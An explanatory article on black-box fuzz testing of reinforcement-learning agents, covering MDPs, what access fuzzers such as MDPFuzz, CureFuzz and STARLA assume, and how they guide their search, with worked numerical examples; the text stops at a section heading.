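# Black-box fuzz testing of reinforcement-learning agents: what testers can see and what limited access costs

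## Trained agents, their environments and fuzz testing

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program acts in an environment, usually a simulator, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts itself to earn more. Training produces a decision rule called the policy, which in most current work is a neural network. Engineers use such policies for drone navigation, robot control and driving, as Kang, You and colleagues note in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026). A failure in any of these uses can hurt people.

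Fuzz testing, or fuzzing, is one way to look for failures before they happen in use. The tester generates many starting situations, runs the policy from each, and records the runs that end badly. Most fuzzers for policies treat the network as a black box, which means they run it and record its behaviour without reading its weights. Most also do not use the equations that govern the environment or the reward formula. This suits a tester who did not build the system, but the limited access may slow the search or leave failures undiscovered.

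### A policy and its environment

The usual mathematical description of the task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. A simulated robot called BipedalWalker makes a convenient example, because most of the published fuzzers use it as a test case. It has a body (the "hull") and two legs with a motor at each hip and knee, and it has to cross a strip of terrain from left to right. The Farama Foundation's *Bipedal Walker* page, part of the documentation for a free library of training environments, gives the details that fill in the parts of the MDP:

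- The set of states, S. The policy receives 24 numbers at each step: the hull's angle and speeds, the positions and speeds of the joints, whether each leg touches the ground, and ten distance readings from a lidar rangefinder.
- The set of actions, A. An action is four motor speeds, each between −1 and 1.
- The transition function, T. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the policy takes action a in state s. For the walker, this is the physics simulation.
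- The reward function, R. The walker earns points for moving forward, more than 300 in total by the far end. It pays a little for motor torque and loses 100 points if it falls.

The policy, written π, maps a state to an action. A deterministic policy always returns the same action for the same state, while a stochastic one draws its action from a probability distribution. Training searches for a policy that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards,

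$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \geq 1} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t\right],$$

where r_t is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Fuzzers generally work with something simpler, the cumulative reward, which is the plain sum of the rewards in one run. They also leave the policy fixed: it learns nothing while the test goes on.

One run is called an episode. The simulator starts in an initial state s₀, the policy returns an action, and the simulator computes the next state s₁. Repeating these steps produces a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, and so on. The walker's episode ends when the hull touches the ground, the walker passes the end of the terrain, or the episode reaches a step limit.

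The "Markov" assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action. This holds for the simulator as a whole, but not quite for the 24 numbers the policy receives, which contain no coordinates and don't show a pit beyond the lidar's reach. Papers on policy testing tend to use "state" for both the simulator's full state and these numbers. This is usually harmless, but it can confuse a reader who wants to know exactly what a fuzzer varies.

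### Fuzzing an ordinary program

Fuzzing is much older than its use on policies. According to the survey *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018), Barton Miller and colleagues coined "fuzz" in 1990 for a program that feeds a stream of random characters to another program. The survey defines fuzzing as running a program on inputs from a space that extends beyond the program's expected inputs.

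Suppose the target is a program that displays images. The tester collects some valid image files as seeds. The fuzzer picks a seed, mutates it by flipping a few bits, and opens the altered file in the program. The fuzzer then applies an oracle, a rule that decides whether the run counts as a failure. Early fuzzers counted a run as a failure only if the program crashed.

Many fuzzers add feedback, most often code coverage, a record of which parts of the program's code an input has exercised. *From Coverage to Causes* (2025), a study of fuzzing for JavaScript engines, describes the usual cycle. The fuzzer picks a seed, mutates it, runs the program and measures coverage; if the mutant reached code that no earlier input had reached, it joins the seeds. Small changes can then accumulate over many rounds and take the fuzzer into parts of the program that a single random change would be very unlikely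 to reach. In the notation of *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026), a fuzzer of this kind computes its next input as

$$x_{t+1} = \mathcal{R}(x_t, G_t),$$

where x_t is the current input, 𝓡 is the mutation rule, and G_t is everything the fuzzer has stored so far, such as its seeds, their scores and the coverage.

Nothing in this procedure requires the target to be a file reader. Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, write it as a loop around six replaceable functions: make the first seeds, choose one, mutate it, evaluate the result, decide whether the result is interesting, and decide when to stop. Someone who wants to fuzz a policy has to supply new versions of those six. (Using reinforcement learning to steer a fuzzer of ordinary software, as Böttinger, Godefroid and Singh did in *Deep Reinforcement Fuzzing*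 (2018), is a different subject.)

### The same loop around a policy

The comparison with program fuzzing appears explicitly in *Coverage-based Scene Fuzzing for Virtual Autonomous Driving Testing* (2021), where changes to a driving scene play the part of mutations and vehicle collisions the part of program crashes. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021), in *MDPFuzz*, applied the idea to policies in general, with what they describe as the first black-box fuzzing framework for models that solve MDPs. For the walker, the parts correspond like this:

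| Part | Image program | BipedalWalker policy |
|---|---|---|
| Test input | An image file | An initial state: the layout of the terrain |
| Mutation | Flip some bits | Change one or more obstacles |
| Execution | Open the file once | Run one episode, up to 300 steps |
| Failure | The program crashes | The walker falls |
| Feedback | Code reached for the first time | The state sequence and the cumulative reward |

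Code coverage drops out because it would be nearly useless here. The program that evaluates a neural network executes much the same instructions whatever numbers go in, so almost any episode would "cover" it. The fuzzer needs some other guidance, that is, a signal for choosing which seeds to keep and mutate. Particular tools differ mainly in that signal. The loop itself is common to nearly all of them:

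1. Draw a set of initial states at random, run the policy from each, and store them as seeds.
2. Choose a seed, usually with a preference for those that the guidance rates as promising.
3. Mutate it slightly to get a new initial state.
4. Check that the new state is a legitimate start for the task, and discard it if not.
5. Run one episode from it and record the state sequence and cumulative reward.
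6. Apply the oracle. If the episode failed, add the initial state to the list of findings.
7. If it did not fail but the guidance rates it as promising, keep it as a seed. Go back to step 2 until the time or the number of test runs is used up.

Pang and colleagues spent two hours on step 1 and twelve on the rest, and several later studies copied the twelve-hour figure. Random testing, the natural baseline, repeatedly draws new initial states and applies the oracle, without seeds or guidance.

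Step 4 differs from program fuzzing. An image program should handle any file without crashing, so a malformed file is a fair test. But a walker that starts in front of an impassable pit will fall whatever the policy does, so testers learn nothing about the policy from the fall. Pang and colleagues therefore require an initial state to be valid and solvable, meaning that an optimal policy starting there would never crash. Testers don't have an optimal policy for environments like these, so they design the inputs to be solvable as best they can. For the walker, they keep the first stretch of ground flat and put flat ground between obstacles.

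A tester could also change the environment partway through an episode. Pang and colleagues decided against this because moving a car between two video frames breaks the continuity of the scene, and a collision after such a jump may be impossible on a real road. They accept that their fuzzer may miss some bugs as a result.

### What counts as a crash

In this literature, a "crash" is a failure at the task, which can happen even when the software is running normally. Pang and colleagues call an initial state crash-triggering if any later state in its sequence is a crash state, and they leave the tester to define crash states for each environment. In *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, He, Yang and colleagues (2025) use the word just as broadly, for a collision in one setting and a fall in another. They do not count a low cumulative reward as a crash, so a walker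 that moves slowly but stays upright has performed badly without crashing.

Much of the earlier testing of neural networks checked single decisions, such as whether an image classifier changes its answer when the picture gets slightly darker. Pang and colleagues tested how much a single bad decision matters in driving. They ran a policy from 1,000 random initial states for 100 frames each and forced the steering fully left or right in randomly chosen frames. No runs ended in a collision with 1% of frames altered, 2.3% did with 10% altered, and 11.5% did with 50% altered. These figures probably understate the danger of real errors, because a policy's own mistakes may well cluster at the worst moments, while randomly placed errors do not. Still, an oracle that flagged every odd steering command, instead of waiting for a collision, would mostly flag commands the car recovers from.

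Studies of the same environment also define a crash differently. In the CARLA driving simulator, Pang and colleagues count collisions with vehicles or buildings. Kang and colleagues also count a car that fails to reach its destination within 200 steps, so a car stuck in a traffic jam counts as a crash in their study but as a success in the other. The raw crash counts from the two studies are therefore not comparable.

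The number of crashes also does not equal the number of defects. Klees and colleagues showed this for ordinary software, using a small utility whose fixes they could check. Nine patches fixed all 57,142 crashing inputs that the standard coverage heuristic had classed as unique. Testers can't count defects this way in a neural network, because it has no patches to count. Kang and colleagues treat two crashes as distinct if either the initial state or the resulting trajectory differs. This rule is easy to apply, but it can count one weakness in the policy as thousands of "unique" crashes.

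### Environments that recur in the experiments

MountainCar is the simplest. An underpowered car sits in a valley and has to rock back and forth to gather enough speed to climb the right-hand hill; its state is two numbers, position x and velocity v, and its action a is 0 (push left), 1 (coast) or 2 (push right). The Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car* page prints the entire transition function:

$$v_{t+1} = v_t + 0.001\,(a_t - 1) - 0.0025\cos(3x_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + v_{t+1},$$

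with limits on both values. The reward is −1 per step, and since there is nothing to hit except the ends of the track, "crash" here means failing to reach the top within 200 steps.

BipedalWalker is harder. The walker always starts in the same pose and the fuzzer varies the terrain, so "initial state" here means the terrain. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) describes the terrain as 15 codes, each standing for flat ground, a pit, steps or a stump, though Kang and colleagues call the 15-number input continuous. Four options in each of 15 places give 4¹⁵ terrains, a little over a billion. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, random testing ran about 445,000 episodes in twelve hours, and the policy under test fell on 1.6% of randomly drawn terrains.

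CARLA is an open-source simulator of city driving. A typical policy receives camera images and the car's speed and returns steering, throttle and brake commands. The test input sets up the traffic. Pang and colleagues vary the starting positions and angles of 100 vehicles, while Kang and colleagues use 66 numbers that also cover the route and the weather. Episodes are slow, so the same twelve hours allowed only about 2,400 random tests, or one every 18 seconds. Episodes also may not repeat exactly, because the simulator randomly chooses which way other vehicles turn at intersections and offers no way to fix the choice, as Mazouni and Gotlieb found in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2024).

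ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The original uses a large lookup table, which the version that fuzzers test replaces with 45 small neural networks to save memory. The networks use the positions and speeds of the two aircraft to select one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The developers trained these networks by supervised learning, on examples labelled with the best action, so ACAS Xu is not, strictly speaking, a reinforcement-learning agent. But it makes a sequence of decisions in a changing environment, and a black-box fuzzer can test it the same way it tests reinforcement-learning agents, treating a mid-air collision as the crash.

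## What a black-box fuzzer can see and control

The term "black-box" describes a tester's access to the policy's network but doesn't specify what the tester can do with the environment. A fuzzer needs to restart the environment thousands of times from chosen starting points and, in most designs, to receive a reward value for each episode. Papers tend to spread these requirements across an assumptions paragraph, an algorithm listing and an appendix, so finding out what a given method needs takes some work.

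### Knowing, observing and controlling

A tester can have three kinds of access. They *know* a component if they have its formula or parameters, such as the equations of motion or the network's weights. They *observe* a value if they can read it while an episode runs, such as a state, action or reward. They *control* whatever they can set, above all the initial state and when the environment resets.

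A tester who knows MountainCar's equations, which fit on two lines, can work out on paper that a car at rest at x = −0.5 will have a velocity of about 0.0008 after one push to the right. A tester without the equations can get the same number by placing the car there, sending the action "push right" and reading the velocity. To learn about states that nobody has run, the first tester can differentiate the equations or work backwards from a failure, but the second has to keep running episodes.

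In the pseudocode of MDPFuzz, Pang and colleagues wrap the whole interaction between policy and environment in one function. With the name "run" for that function, it looks like this:

$$\mathrm{run}(s_0) = \big(s_0, s_1, \dots, s_{M-1};\; r\big),$$

where M is the number of recorded states and r is the cumulative reward. The tester controls the argument s₀ and observes the output. Inside the function sit three things the tester may or may not know: the policy π, the transition function T and the reward function R. Knowledge of one doesn't imply knowledge of the others. Someone who tests a sealed policy in an open-source simulator can read T and R but not π. Someone who downloads the weights of a policy for a physical robot can read π, but has no exact formula for the floor it walks on.

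### White-box, grey-box, data-box and black-box

The usual names for access levels mostly describe access to the policy π. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) classifies tests of deep-learning systems by whether they require access to the network's internals and its training data. White-box testing requires both, black-box testing requires neither, and data-box testing requires only the training data. For a reinforcement-learning agent, the training data is a log of the episodes it ran while learning.

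Zolfagharian and colleagues argue that testers often have this log even when they can't see inside the network. That is plausible for a test team in the same company or a customer with a cooperative vendor, but much less so for an outsider. A log can partly replace a runnable environment. *DreamTest* (2026) uses a log of each episode's starting configuration, observations, actions, rewards and end to train a model that imitates the environment and the agent together. Given a new configuration, the model generates a batch of imagined episodes and combines its failure predictions into one score, without running the real simulator.

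"Grey-box" is the least precise of the four names. Kang and colleagues describe fuzzing as using "black-box and grey-box information". *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2019) uses the word for an attacker who has partial information about the agent or its training environment and trains a second agent as a stand-in. Because the meaning varies, it is safer to list what the tester has access to.

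### What five methods assume

Five methods cover most of the range. MDPFuzz and CureFuzz, a curiosity-driven fuzzer by He and colleagues, follow the loop of seeds, mutation and guidance. STARLA, by Zolfagharian and colleagues, runs a genetic search that splices and mutates recorded episodes. Delta, from *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026), first fuzzes for crashes, then uses the recorded episodes to train a rival agent and looks for starts where the rival earns more reward. It comes from a group that overlaps with CureFuzz's. *CORE-RL* (Santhosh, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), which is not a fuzzer, runs a vendor's policy from randomly drawn starts and computes an upper bound on its probability of failure.

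In the table, "yes" means the method needs the item, and "no" means the paper declares it unavailable or unnecessary. "Unused" means the paper makes no explicit assumption about the item, but the method works without it. "Unstated" means the paper doesn't make clear whether the method needs the item.

| | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz | STARLA | Delta | CORE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Know:* weights and activations | No, while fuzzing | No | No | No | No |
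| *Know:* training data | No | Unused | Yes | Unused | No |
| *Know:* transition formula | No | No | Unused | No | No |
| *Know:* reward formula | No | No | Yes | Unstated | Vendor's no, tester's own yes |
| *Know:* valid initial states | Yes | Yes | Yes, for realistic mutations | A range to sample; validity check unstated | A distribution to sample |
| *Observe:* action scores | Unused | Unused | Yes | Unused | No |
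| *Observe:* visited states | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Observe:* reward values | Episode total | Episode total | Episode total | Every step | From the tester's own reward |
| *Control:* runnable environment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, the tester's own |
| *Control:* choice of initial state | Yes | Yes | Yes, and some later observations | Yes | Random draws only |
| *Assume:* frozen policy | Unstated | Yes | Unstated | Unstated | Yes |
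| *Assume:* determinism | Unstated | Unstated | Policy only | Policy and environment | No |

The first row has a qualification for MDPFuzz because Pang and colleagues read neuron activations, but only after fuzzing ends, to compare crashes with normal runs and to build a detector.

STARLA needs more than its data-box label suggests. It treats two states as equivalent if the network scores every action about equally in both. To compare them, it sorts each score into a numbered bucket of width d:

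$$b(s,a) = \lceil Q(s,a)/d \rceil.$$

Here Q(s, a) is the network's estimate of the future reward if the agent takes action a in state s. Two states match if the bucket number b is the same for every action, so a larger d makes the grouping coarser. STARLA also measures the gap in probability between the chosen action and the runner-up, and steers its search towards episodes where this gap is small. The Q-values and probabilities are outputs of the network, so a tester can use them without access to its weights. But STARLA can't run as published if the interface returns only the chosen action.

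The entry for STARLA's reward formula has a similar origin. To save simulation time, the search joins the beginning of one recorded episode to the end of another without running the result. The environment therefore returns no reward for the spliced episode, so the tool computes one from the reward function. The recorded reward for each step would probably work too, since every step in the splice comes from an episode the agent ran.

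Unlike the other fuzzers, STARLA can also change what the policy observes. When it finally replays a promising episode, the policy sometimes picks a different action from the recorded one. STARLA then replaces the policy's observation with the recorded state and tries again, and it drops the episode if the action still differs. Zolfagharian and colleagues defend the swap on the ground that real sensors are noisy and that the swapped states are very similar. They report that 94% of these states in the Cart-Pole task, and 99% in their version of MountainCar, lay within a cosine distance of 0.25. That threshold is loose, because it allows an angle of about 41 degrees between two state vectors and ignores their lengths. Some of the failures may therefore depend on observations that the environment would not produce at that point.

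#### Valid starts and repeatable runs

The need to know which initial states are valid is easy to overlook because it sounds like a set-up detail. In the CureFuzz paper, He and colleagues explicitly assume that the tester knows the legitimate state space and can draw seeds from it. For aircraft, this means knowing a few ranges, such as a speed cap of 1,100 feet per second. For a CARLA scene described by 66 numbers, Kang and colleagues consider it impractical to check every configuration directly.

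Their solution is to use a second policy, trained independently and chosen for its low failure rate. A crash counts only if the second policy completes the task from the same start. This conservative rule removes impossible starts, but it also removes every solvable start on which both policies fail, and those may be the hard cases a tester most wants to see. The tester also needs more access, because the environment must be able to run somebody else's policy too.

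If the policy and the environment are both deterministic, as He and colleagues assume for Delta, one run shows whether a starting state leads to failure. In a stochastic environment, the outcome can vary between runs from the same starting state, so one crash shows only that failure is possible from there. The MDPFuzz and CureFuzz papers don't state whether they assume determinism, although both test in CARLA, where traffic does not repeat exactly. CORE-RL assumes randomness and requires episodes to be statistically independent, because its confidence bound depends on this.

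### Unknown formulas, open environment

He et al. write that CureFuzz needs no "knowledge of the environment's transition dynamics or reward mechanism", yet the function that monitors each episode returns the full state sequence and the cumulative reward. Both are true because the tester doesn't have the formulas for T and R, but the simulator evaluates them at every step. The tester can therefore get the next state and the reward for any starting state they try. The same holds for MDPFuzz.

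*Gimitest* (2026), a tool for testing policies, needs access to only two methods of a standard simulator: "reset", which begins a new episode, and "step", which takes an action and advances the simulation. An ordinary reset usually draws the initial state at random, but a fuzzer has to choose it, so the tester also needs a way to write values into the simulator before the episode begins. Gimitest has a separate stage for this, and another after each step that can change the observation or the environment's state.

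Pang and colleagues call their assumptions realistic even for commercial models. They argue that a tester can observe states and actions in a typical environment and derive rewards from the states. This works in a simulator, but outside one the tester still needs the reward formula. Someone who films a car on a public road, for example, can record where it goes but can't compute its cumulative reward without that formula.

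A more exact description of the black-box fuzzer would be "closed network, open environment". It assumes a policy that stays the same during the test, a simulator that restarts from a chosen state, a description of which starts are fair, and usually a reward total for each episode. None of this is unreasonable for a developer or a well-equipped customer. It is simply much more than the word "black-box" promises. (What the tester loses without the formulas for dynamics and reward is a separate matter.)

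### The stricter setting in work on attacks

Researchers who study attacks on trained agents use "black-box" to mean more limited access. An attacker typically tries to make an agent misbehave by slightly altering what it perceives. Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker knows nothing about the agent, its training method or its training settings, and can't access the training environment or query the agent. Before the attack, they can only watch the agent play and record what it saw and did.

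This goes well beyond what earlier attacks assumed. Of the four previous set-ups that Zhao and colleagues compare, three gave the attacker the training environment and the fourth gave the attacker the weights. Access to the environment matters because it lets the attacker train a stand-in for the target and try attacks on the stand-in first.

*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) considers an attacker with even less access. The attacker targets a team of cooperating agents but cannot see their actions, rewards or training environment, or query their policies. In one version, the attacker can read and alter the agents' observations, like someone intercepting messages on a network. In the other, the attacker can alter the observations but not read them, like someone jamming a GPS signal with false positions.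 The attacker is assumed to know the number of agents and the size and numerical limits of the observations. The paper's comparison of earlier attacks separates what the attacker knows from what the attacker can change, which is close to the division between knowing, observing and controlling.

That division also explains why attackers and fuzzers cannot be ranked on a single scale of access. The attacker knows and observes less than a fuzzer does, but can change the agent's observations in the middle of an episode. MDPFuzz, CureFuzz and Delta only set the starting conditions and do not intervene once the episode begins.

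Work on attacks does not always use the strict meaning of "black-box" either. *SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a black-box attack on agents that take camera images as input, but the attack still interacts with the environment. It trains a model of the environment's dynamics to reduce the number of interactions it needs. In both the testing and attack literature, readers have to check what a "black-box" tester or attacker may run.

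A fuzzer could not work in the strict setting. Without the training environment or some substitute, it would have no run(s₀) to call, so it could not run a test from a chosen start.

### Three cases

#### A sealed policy in the tester's simulator

Santhosh and colleagues describe a telecoms operator that buys a policy to adjust its antennas. The vendor delivers the policy as a sealed program or a remote service to protect its intellectual property. At each step, the operator's own simulator produces a state, the operator sends it to the policy, the policy returns an action, and the simulator advances. The operator chooses the starting states, records the states that follow, and computes rewards from its own performance targets. This access is enough for MDPFuzz and CureFuzz, but not for STARLA, which also needs the action scores and the training log.

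However, the tester's environment is not the one the vendor trained in. Santhosh and colleagues model the two as separate decision processes that share states and actions but differ in transition probabilities, rewards and safety costs. The difference can greatly change how often a policy fails. In one of their navigation tasks, the best of four policies failed in 2.9% of 10,000 episodes under clean conditions. It failed in 3.0% with random noise on its actions, scaled to 10% of their range, and in 68% with the same noise on its observations as well. If a tester's simulator renders sensor readings slightly differently from the vendor's, many of the failures the tester finds may come from the mismatch. Those failures could still be worth knowing about if the tester's simulator is closer to real use than the vendor's.

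#### A policy that runs only in the vendor's simulator

Here the tester submits requests and the vendor returns records, so what the tester can do depends on which requests the vendor accepts and what the records contain. If the vendor accepts starts the tester chooses and returns the states and the reward total, fuzzing works as before. If the vendor returns only "passed" or "failed", MDPFuzz and CureFuzz lose all their guidance, and the tester can do little better than random testing or small variations on known failures. If the vendor resets only to starts of its own choosing, the tester can't search at all, but can still count failures and estimate the failure rate for the vendor's distribution of starts.

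Checking that starts are valid also becomes harder, since the vendor would have to agree to run a second policy. But a cooperative vendor might provide data that an outside tester would normally lack. Zolfagharian and colleagues consider a third party that supplies its training episodes and some random test runs, which STARLA can draw on without reducing its own test budget.

The network's internals are hidden in all of these arrangements, so a tester can't tell from the term "black-box" alone whether fuzzing is possible.

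#### A deployed product that nobody can reset

Someone testing a delivery robot already at work in a city can film it and perhaps obtain its logs, but can't reset it to a chosen state. The tester is in roughly the same position as Zhao and colleagues' attacker before the attack begins. A closed test site would restore some control, because staff could arrange the same scene by hand, but each episode would take minutes or hours, compared with 18 seconds for a random test in CARLA.

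The tester can still find past failures in the logs. But logs are a poor substitute for a search. Zolfagharian and colleagues point out that no set of logs covers everything a system might do, and that unsafe states in safety-critical systems are especially hard to capture. The tester could also train a copy of the policy from the recordings and fuzz the copy in a simulator they build themselves. Zhao and colleagues' copies predicted the next action correctly 93% of the time for an agent that balances a pole on a cart, 86% for a Space Invaders agent and 97% for a Pong agent. At 93%, the copy is wrong about once every 14 steps. Any crash found this way happens to the copy, so to confirm it the tester would have to put the real robot into the same starting state.

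## How fuzzers search with only states and rewards

A tester who can restart the environment gets a sequence of states and a reward total from each episode. The pass-or-fail result is too coarse to guide a search by itself. A walker policy that falls on 1.6% of random terrains passes about 60 times for every fall, and a pass can be either an easy crossing or a near miss. Fuzzers therefore look for finer signals, such as a low reward total, which suggests that the policy struggled, or an unfamiliar state sequence, which suggests behaviour that no earlier test has exercised. MDPFuzz uses both signals. CureFuzz keeps MDPFuzz's search loop but measures novelty differently, and three other methods depart further from that loop.

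### MDPFuzz: sensitivity, selection and retention

For each seed, starting with a random sample, MDPFuzz stores the reward total, a density that measures how familiar the state sequence is, and a sensitivity. Pang and colleagues define the sensitivity of a start s₀ as

$$E(s_0) = \frac{|r - r_\Delta|}{\lVert \Delta s \rVert_2},$$

where r is the cumulative reward from s₀, r_Δ is the cumulative reward after a small random change Δs to that start, and the denominator is the length of the change. Moving a car 3 metres along one axis and 4 along the other, for example, is a change of length 5.

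A high value means a small nudge changes the outcome a lot, so further mutations of this seed have a good chance of producing something different. The measure picks up nearby failures especially well, because the walker's total reward drops sharply if the nudge turns a successful crossing into a fall.

The estimate is noisy, though, because it rests on one random nudge, which the fuzzer never repeats in the published algorithm. A seed right next to a failure can get a low score if the nudge moved it away from the failure.

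In each round, MDPFuzz selects seed k with probability

$$P(k) = \frac{E_k}{\sum_i E_i}.$$

A seed with zero sensitivity is therefore never selected. This could happen fairly often in MountainCar, where the total reward is minus the number of steps and a small perturbation may not change that number.

The fuzzer then mutates the selected seed, checks that the new start is valid, and runs one episode. If the policy crashes, the start goes on the list of findings and does not become a seed. If the policy survives, the fuzzer keeps the new start as a seed when at least one of two conditions holds:

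- the cumulative reward is lower than the parent seed's;
- the density of the state sequence is below a threshold τ.

Under the first condition, the fuzzer compares a mutant's reward only with its parent's. A seed that earned 280 points can have a child that earned 270, then a grandchild that earned 240, and each step may bring the search closer to a crash. But such a line can get stuck at a start where no small mutation lowers the reward. Selecting for novelty as well helps the search continue. On the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, Pang and colleagues found that a version guided only by reward almost stopped finding crashes after four hours, while the full version kept finding them.

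### How MDPFuzz measures novelty

A fuzzer can measure novelty directly by comparing a new state sequence with every stored one and taking the smallest distance, but this gets slower as the store grows. MDPFuzz instead fits a probability density to the earlier sequences. A new sequence with a low density lies far from them and counts as "fresh".

Fitting a density to whole sequences would be hard. In Pang and colleagues' driving example, a sequence has 100 states of 17 numbers each, so the density would have 1,700 dimensions. The Markov property offers a way around this. By the ordinary rules of probability, the density of a sequence is the density of its first state times the density of each later state given everything before it:

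$$p(s_0, \dots, s_{M-1}) = p(s_0)\prod_{t=1}^{M-1} p(s_t \mid s_0, \dots, s_{t-1}).$$

If the next state depends only on the present one, the earlier states drop out of each condition. A conditional density is also a joint density divided by the density of the condition, which gives

$$p(s_0, \dots, s_{M-1}) = p(s_0)\prod_{t=1}^{M-1} \frac{p(s_{t-1}, s_t)}{p(s_{t-1})}.$$

The fuzzer now needs only two densities, one for single states and one for pairs of consecutive states. In the driving example, these have 17 and 34 dimensions. The formula also works for sequences of any length.

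MDPFuzz represents each density as a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of K bell-shaped curves:

$$p(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \phi_k\, \mathcal{N}(s \mid \mu_k, \Sigma_k),$$

where φ_k is the weight of curve k, μ_k its centre and Σ_k its spread and orientation. The standard way to fit a mixture, expectation-maximisation, would go back over all the data whenever a new sequence arrived. Pang and colleagues use an incremental version, DynEM, which keeps running statistics and adjusts them with each fresh sequence. The cost of an update therefore doesn't grow with the number of stored sequences.

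The Markov step is only approximately right for the states a fuzzer usually records, because readings such as the walker's 24 numbers omit part of the simulator's state. The formula also uses the same single-state density at every time step, even though a car is stationary at the start of an episode and usually moving halfway through. These approximations are acceptable because the formula only has to score unfamiliar sequences lower than familiar ones.

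A more practical difficulty is that multiplying so many ratios can produce extreme values. If all 99 ratios in a 100-state sequence equal 1.2, their product is about 70 million. If they all equal 0.8, it is about 3 in ten billion. Mazouni and Gotlieb, who reimplemented MDPFuzz, found that most densities were close to either zero or infinity, and that thresholds of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 gave similar results. In practice, then, the density mostly sorts sequences into novel and not novel, with little information about how novel each one is.

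The code that Pang and colleagues released differs from the formula. It caps each ratio at 1, as if densities were probabilities, but a density can exceed 1. With the cap, the product can only stay level or fall as an episode continues, so length alone tends to make an episode look more novel. The code also updates the single-state mixture with only the first state of a sequence, and the pair mixture with 10% of the states. Pang and colleagues told Mazouni and Gotlieb that the partial update was a good trade-off between efficiency and accuracy.

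### One iteration with numbers

Take MountainCar, with the car's starting position as the test input. The rewards below are invented, and the densities come from Pang and colleagues' own illustration. The pool has three seeds:

| Seed | Start | Reward | Nudge | Reward after nudge | Sensitivity | Selection probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.50 | −120 | 0.02 | −126 | 6 / 0.02 = 300 | 30% |
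| B | −0.40 | −115 | 0.01 | −116 | 1 / 0.01 = 100 | 10% |
| C | −0.58 | −150 | 0.02 | −162 | 12 / 0.02 = 600 | 60% |

The sensitivities add up to 1,000, so dividing each by 1,000 gives the selection probabilities. Suppose the fuzzer draws C and mutates its start from −0.58 to −0.57. The car reaches the top in 148 steps, for a reward of −148.

The run produces no crash. Its reward is slightly higher than C's −150, so the new start does not meet the first condition for being kept. But the density of its state sequence is 0.008, below the threshold of 0.01, so the fuzzer treats the sequence as new and keeps the start as seed D.

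DynEM then updates the two mixtures, which raises the density of this sequence from 0.008 to 0.048. If a later mutant produces a very similar sequence, its density will also be about 0.048, well above the threshold. The fuzzer will discard that mutant unless it earns less reward than its parent.

Measuring seed D's sensitivity takes another episode. If a nudge of 0.01 changes the reward from −148 to −152, the sensitivity is 4 / 0.01 = 400. This brings the total to 1,400, and the selection probabilities become 21% for A, 7% for B, 43% for C and 29% for D. The round takes two episodes, one to test the mutant and one to score it as a seed.

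### CureFuzz: prediction error as novelty

CureFuzz replaces the density with the error of a small neural network. The idea comes from random network distillation, a technique that encourages agents to explore during training. He and colleagues set up two networks with the same architecture. The first, the target, gets random weights that never change. The second, the predictor, learns to reproduce the target's output on the states that the fuzzer encounters. For a sequence of n states, the novelty score is the average squared difference between the two outputs:

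$$i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \lVert T(s_t) - P(s_t) \rVert^2,$$

where T is the target network (not the transition function here) and P is the predictor. After scoring each state, CureFuzz trains the predictor on it.

The target's outputs are useful, though meaningless in themselves, because the predictor can match them only on the kinds of state it has been trained on. After hundreds of tests in which the walker steps over a stump, the error on the next such test will be small. The first test in which the walker lands on its knees will probably produce a larger error, which will shrink if the same thing happens in more tests.

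The algorithm predicts the target network's output for a state that the fuzzer has already observed, although He and colleagues introduce the mechanism as a prediction of the states that follow a given start. Predicting the target's output is an advantage in a random environment. A network that predicted where traffic would go next would keep making errors even on familiar roads, because random turns are unpredictable. The target always gives the same output for the same state, so the error can fall with enough training.

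CureFuzz scores each state separately, while MDPFuzz also uses pairs of consecutive states. Two episodes that visit the same states in a different order therefore get almost the same score from CureFuzz. Averaging the state scores can also hide a brief event, because one unusual state in a 300-step episode has only 1/300 of the total weight.

#### The energy formula

The novelty score has two uses. CureFuzz keeps a mutant if its novelty exceeds a threshold or its reward is lower than its parent's, much as MDPFuzz does. It also includes the novelty in each seed's energy, the number that determines how often the fuzzer selects that seed:

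$$E(s) = e^{-\alpha r} + e^{\beta i} + \gamma r'.$$

Here r is the cumulative reward, i is the novelty and r′ is a term that He and colleagues call robustness. The constants α, β and γ weight the three terms. As in MDPFuzz, a seed's selection probability is its energy divided by the total energy of the pool.

CureFuzz measures "robustness" by slightly perturbing the starting state, running another episode, and taking the distance between the two final states. The name is confusing because a high value means that the policy is less robust. The measure is similar to MDPFuzz's sensitivity, but it compares final states instead of total rewards and does not divide by the size of the perturbation.

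Suppose α = 0.01, β = 1 and γ = 0.1 (all values in this example are invented). A seed with reward 300, novelty 0.1 and robustness 2 has energy 0.05 + 1.11 + 0.20 = 1.36. A second seed with the same reward and robustness but novelty 1 has energy 0.05 + 2.72 + 0.20 = 2.97, so the fuzzer selects it about twice as often. With a larger α, differences in reward could easily outweigh this difference in novelty. The exponentials make the formula quite sensitive to the constants, and a tester would have to set them again for an environment with a different reward scale.

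An advantage of the formula over selection by sensitivity alone is that every seed in the pool keeps some chance of selection. Novelty can't be negative, so the middle term is always at least 1.

### Three other ways to guide the search

#### G-Model: generating starts instead of mutating them

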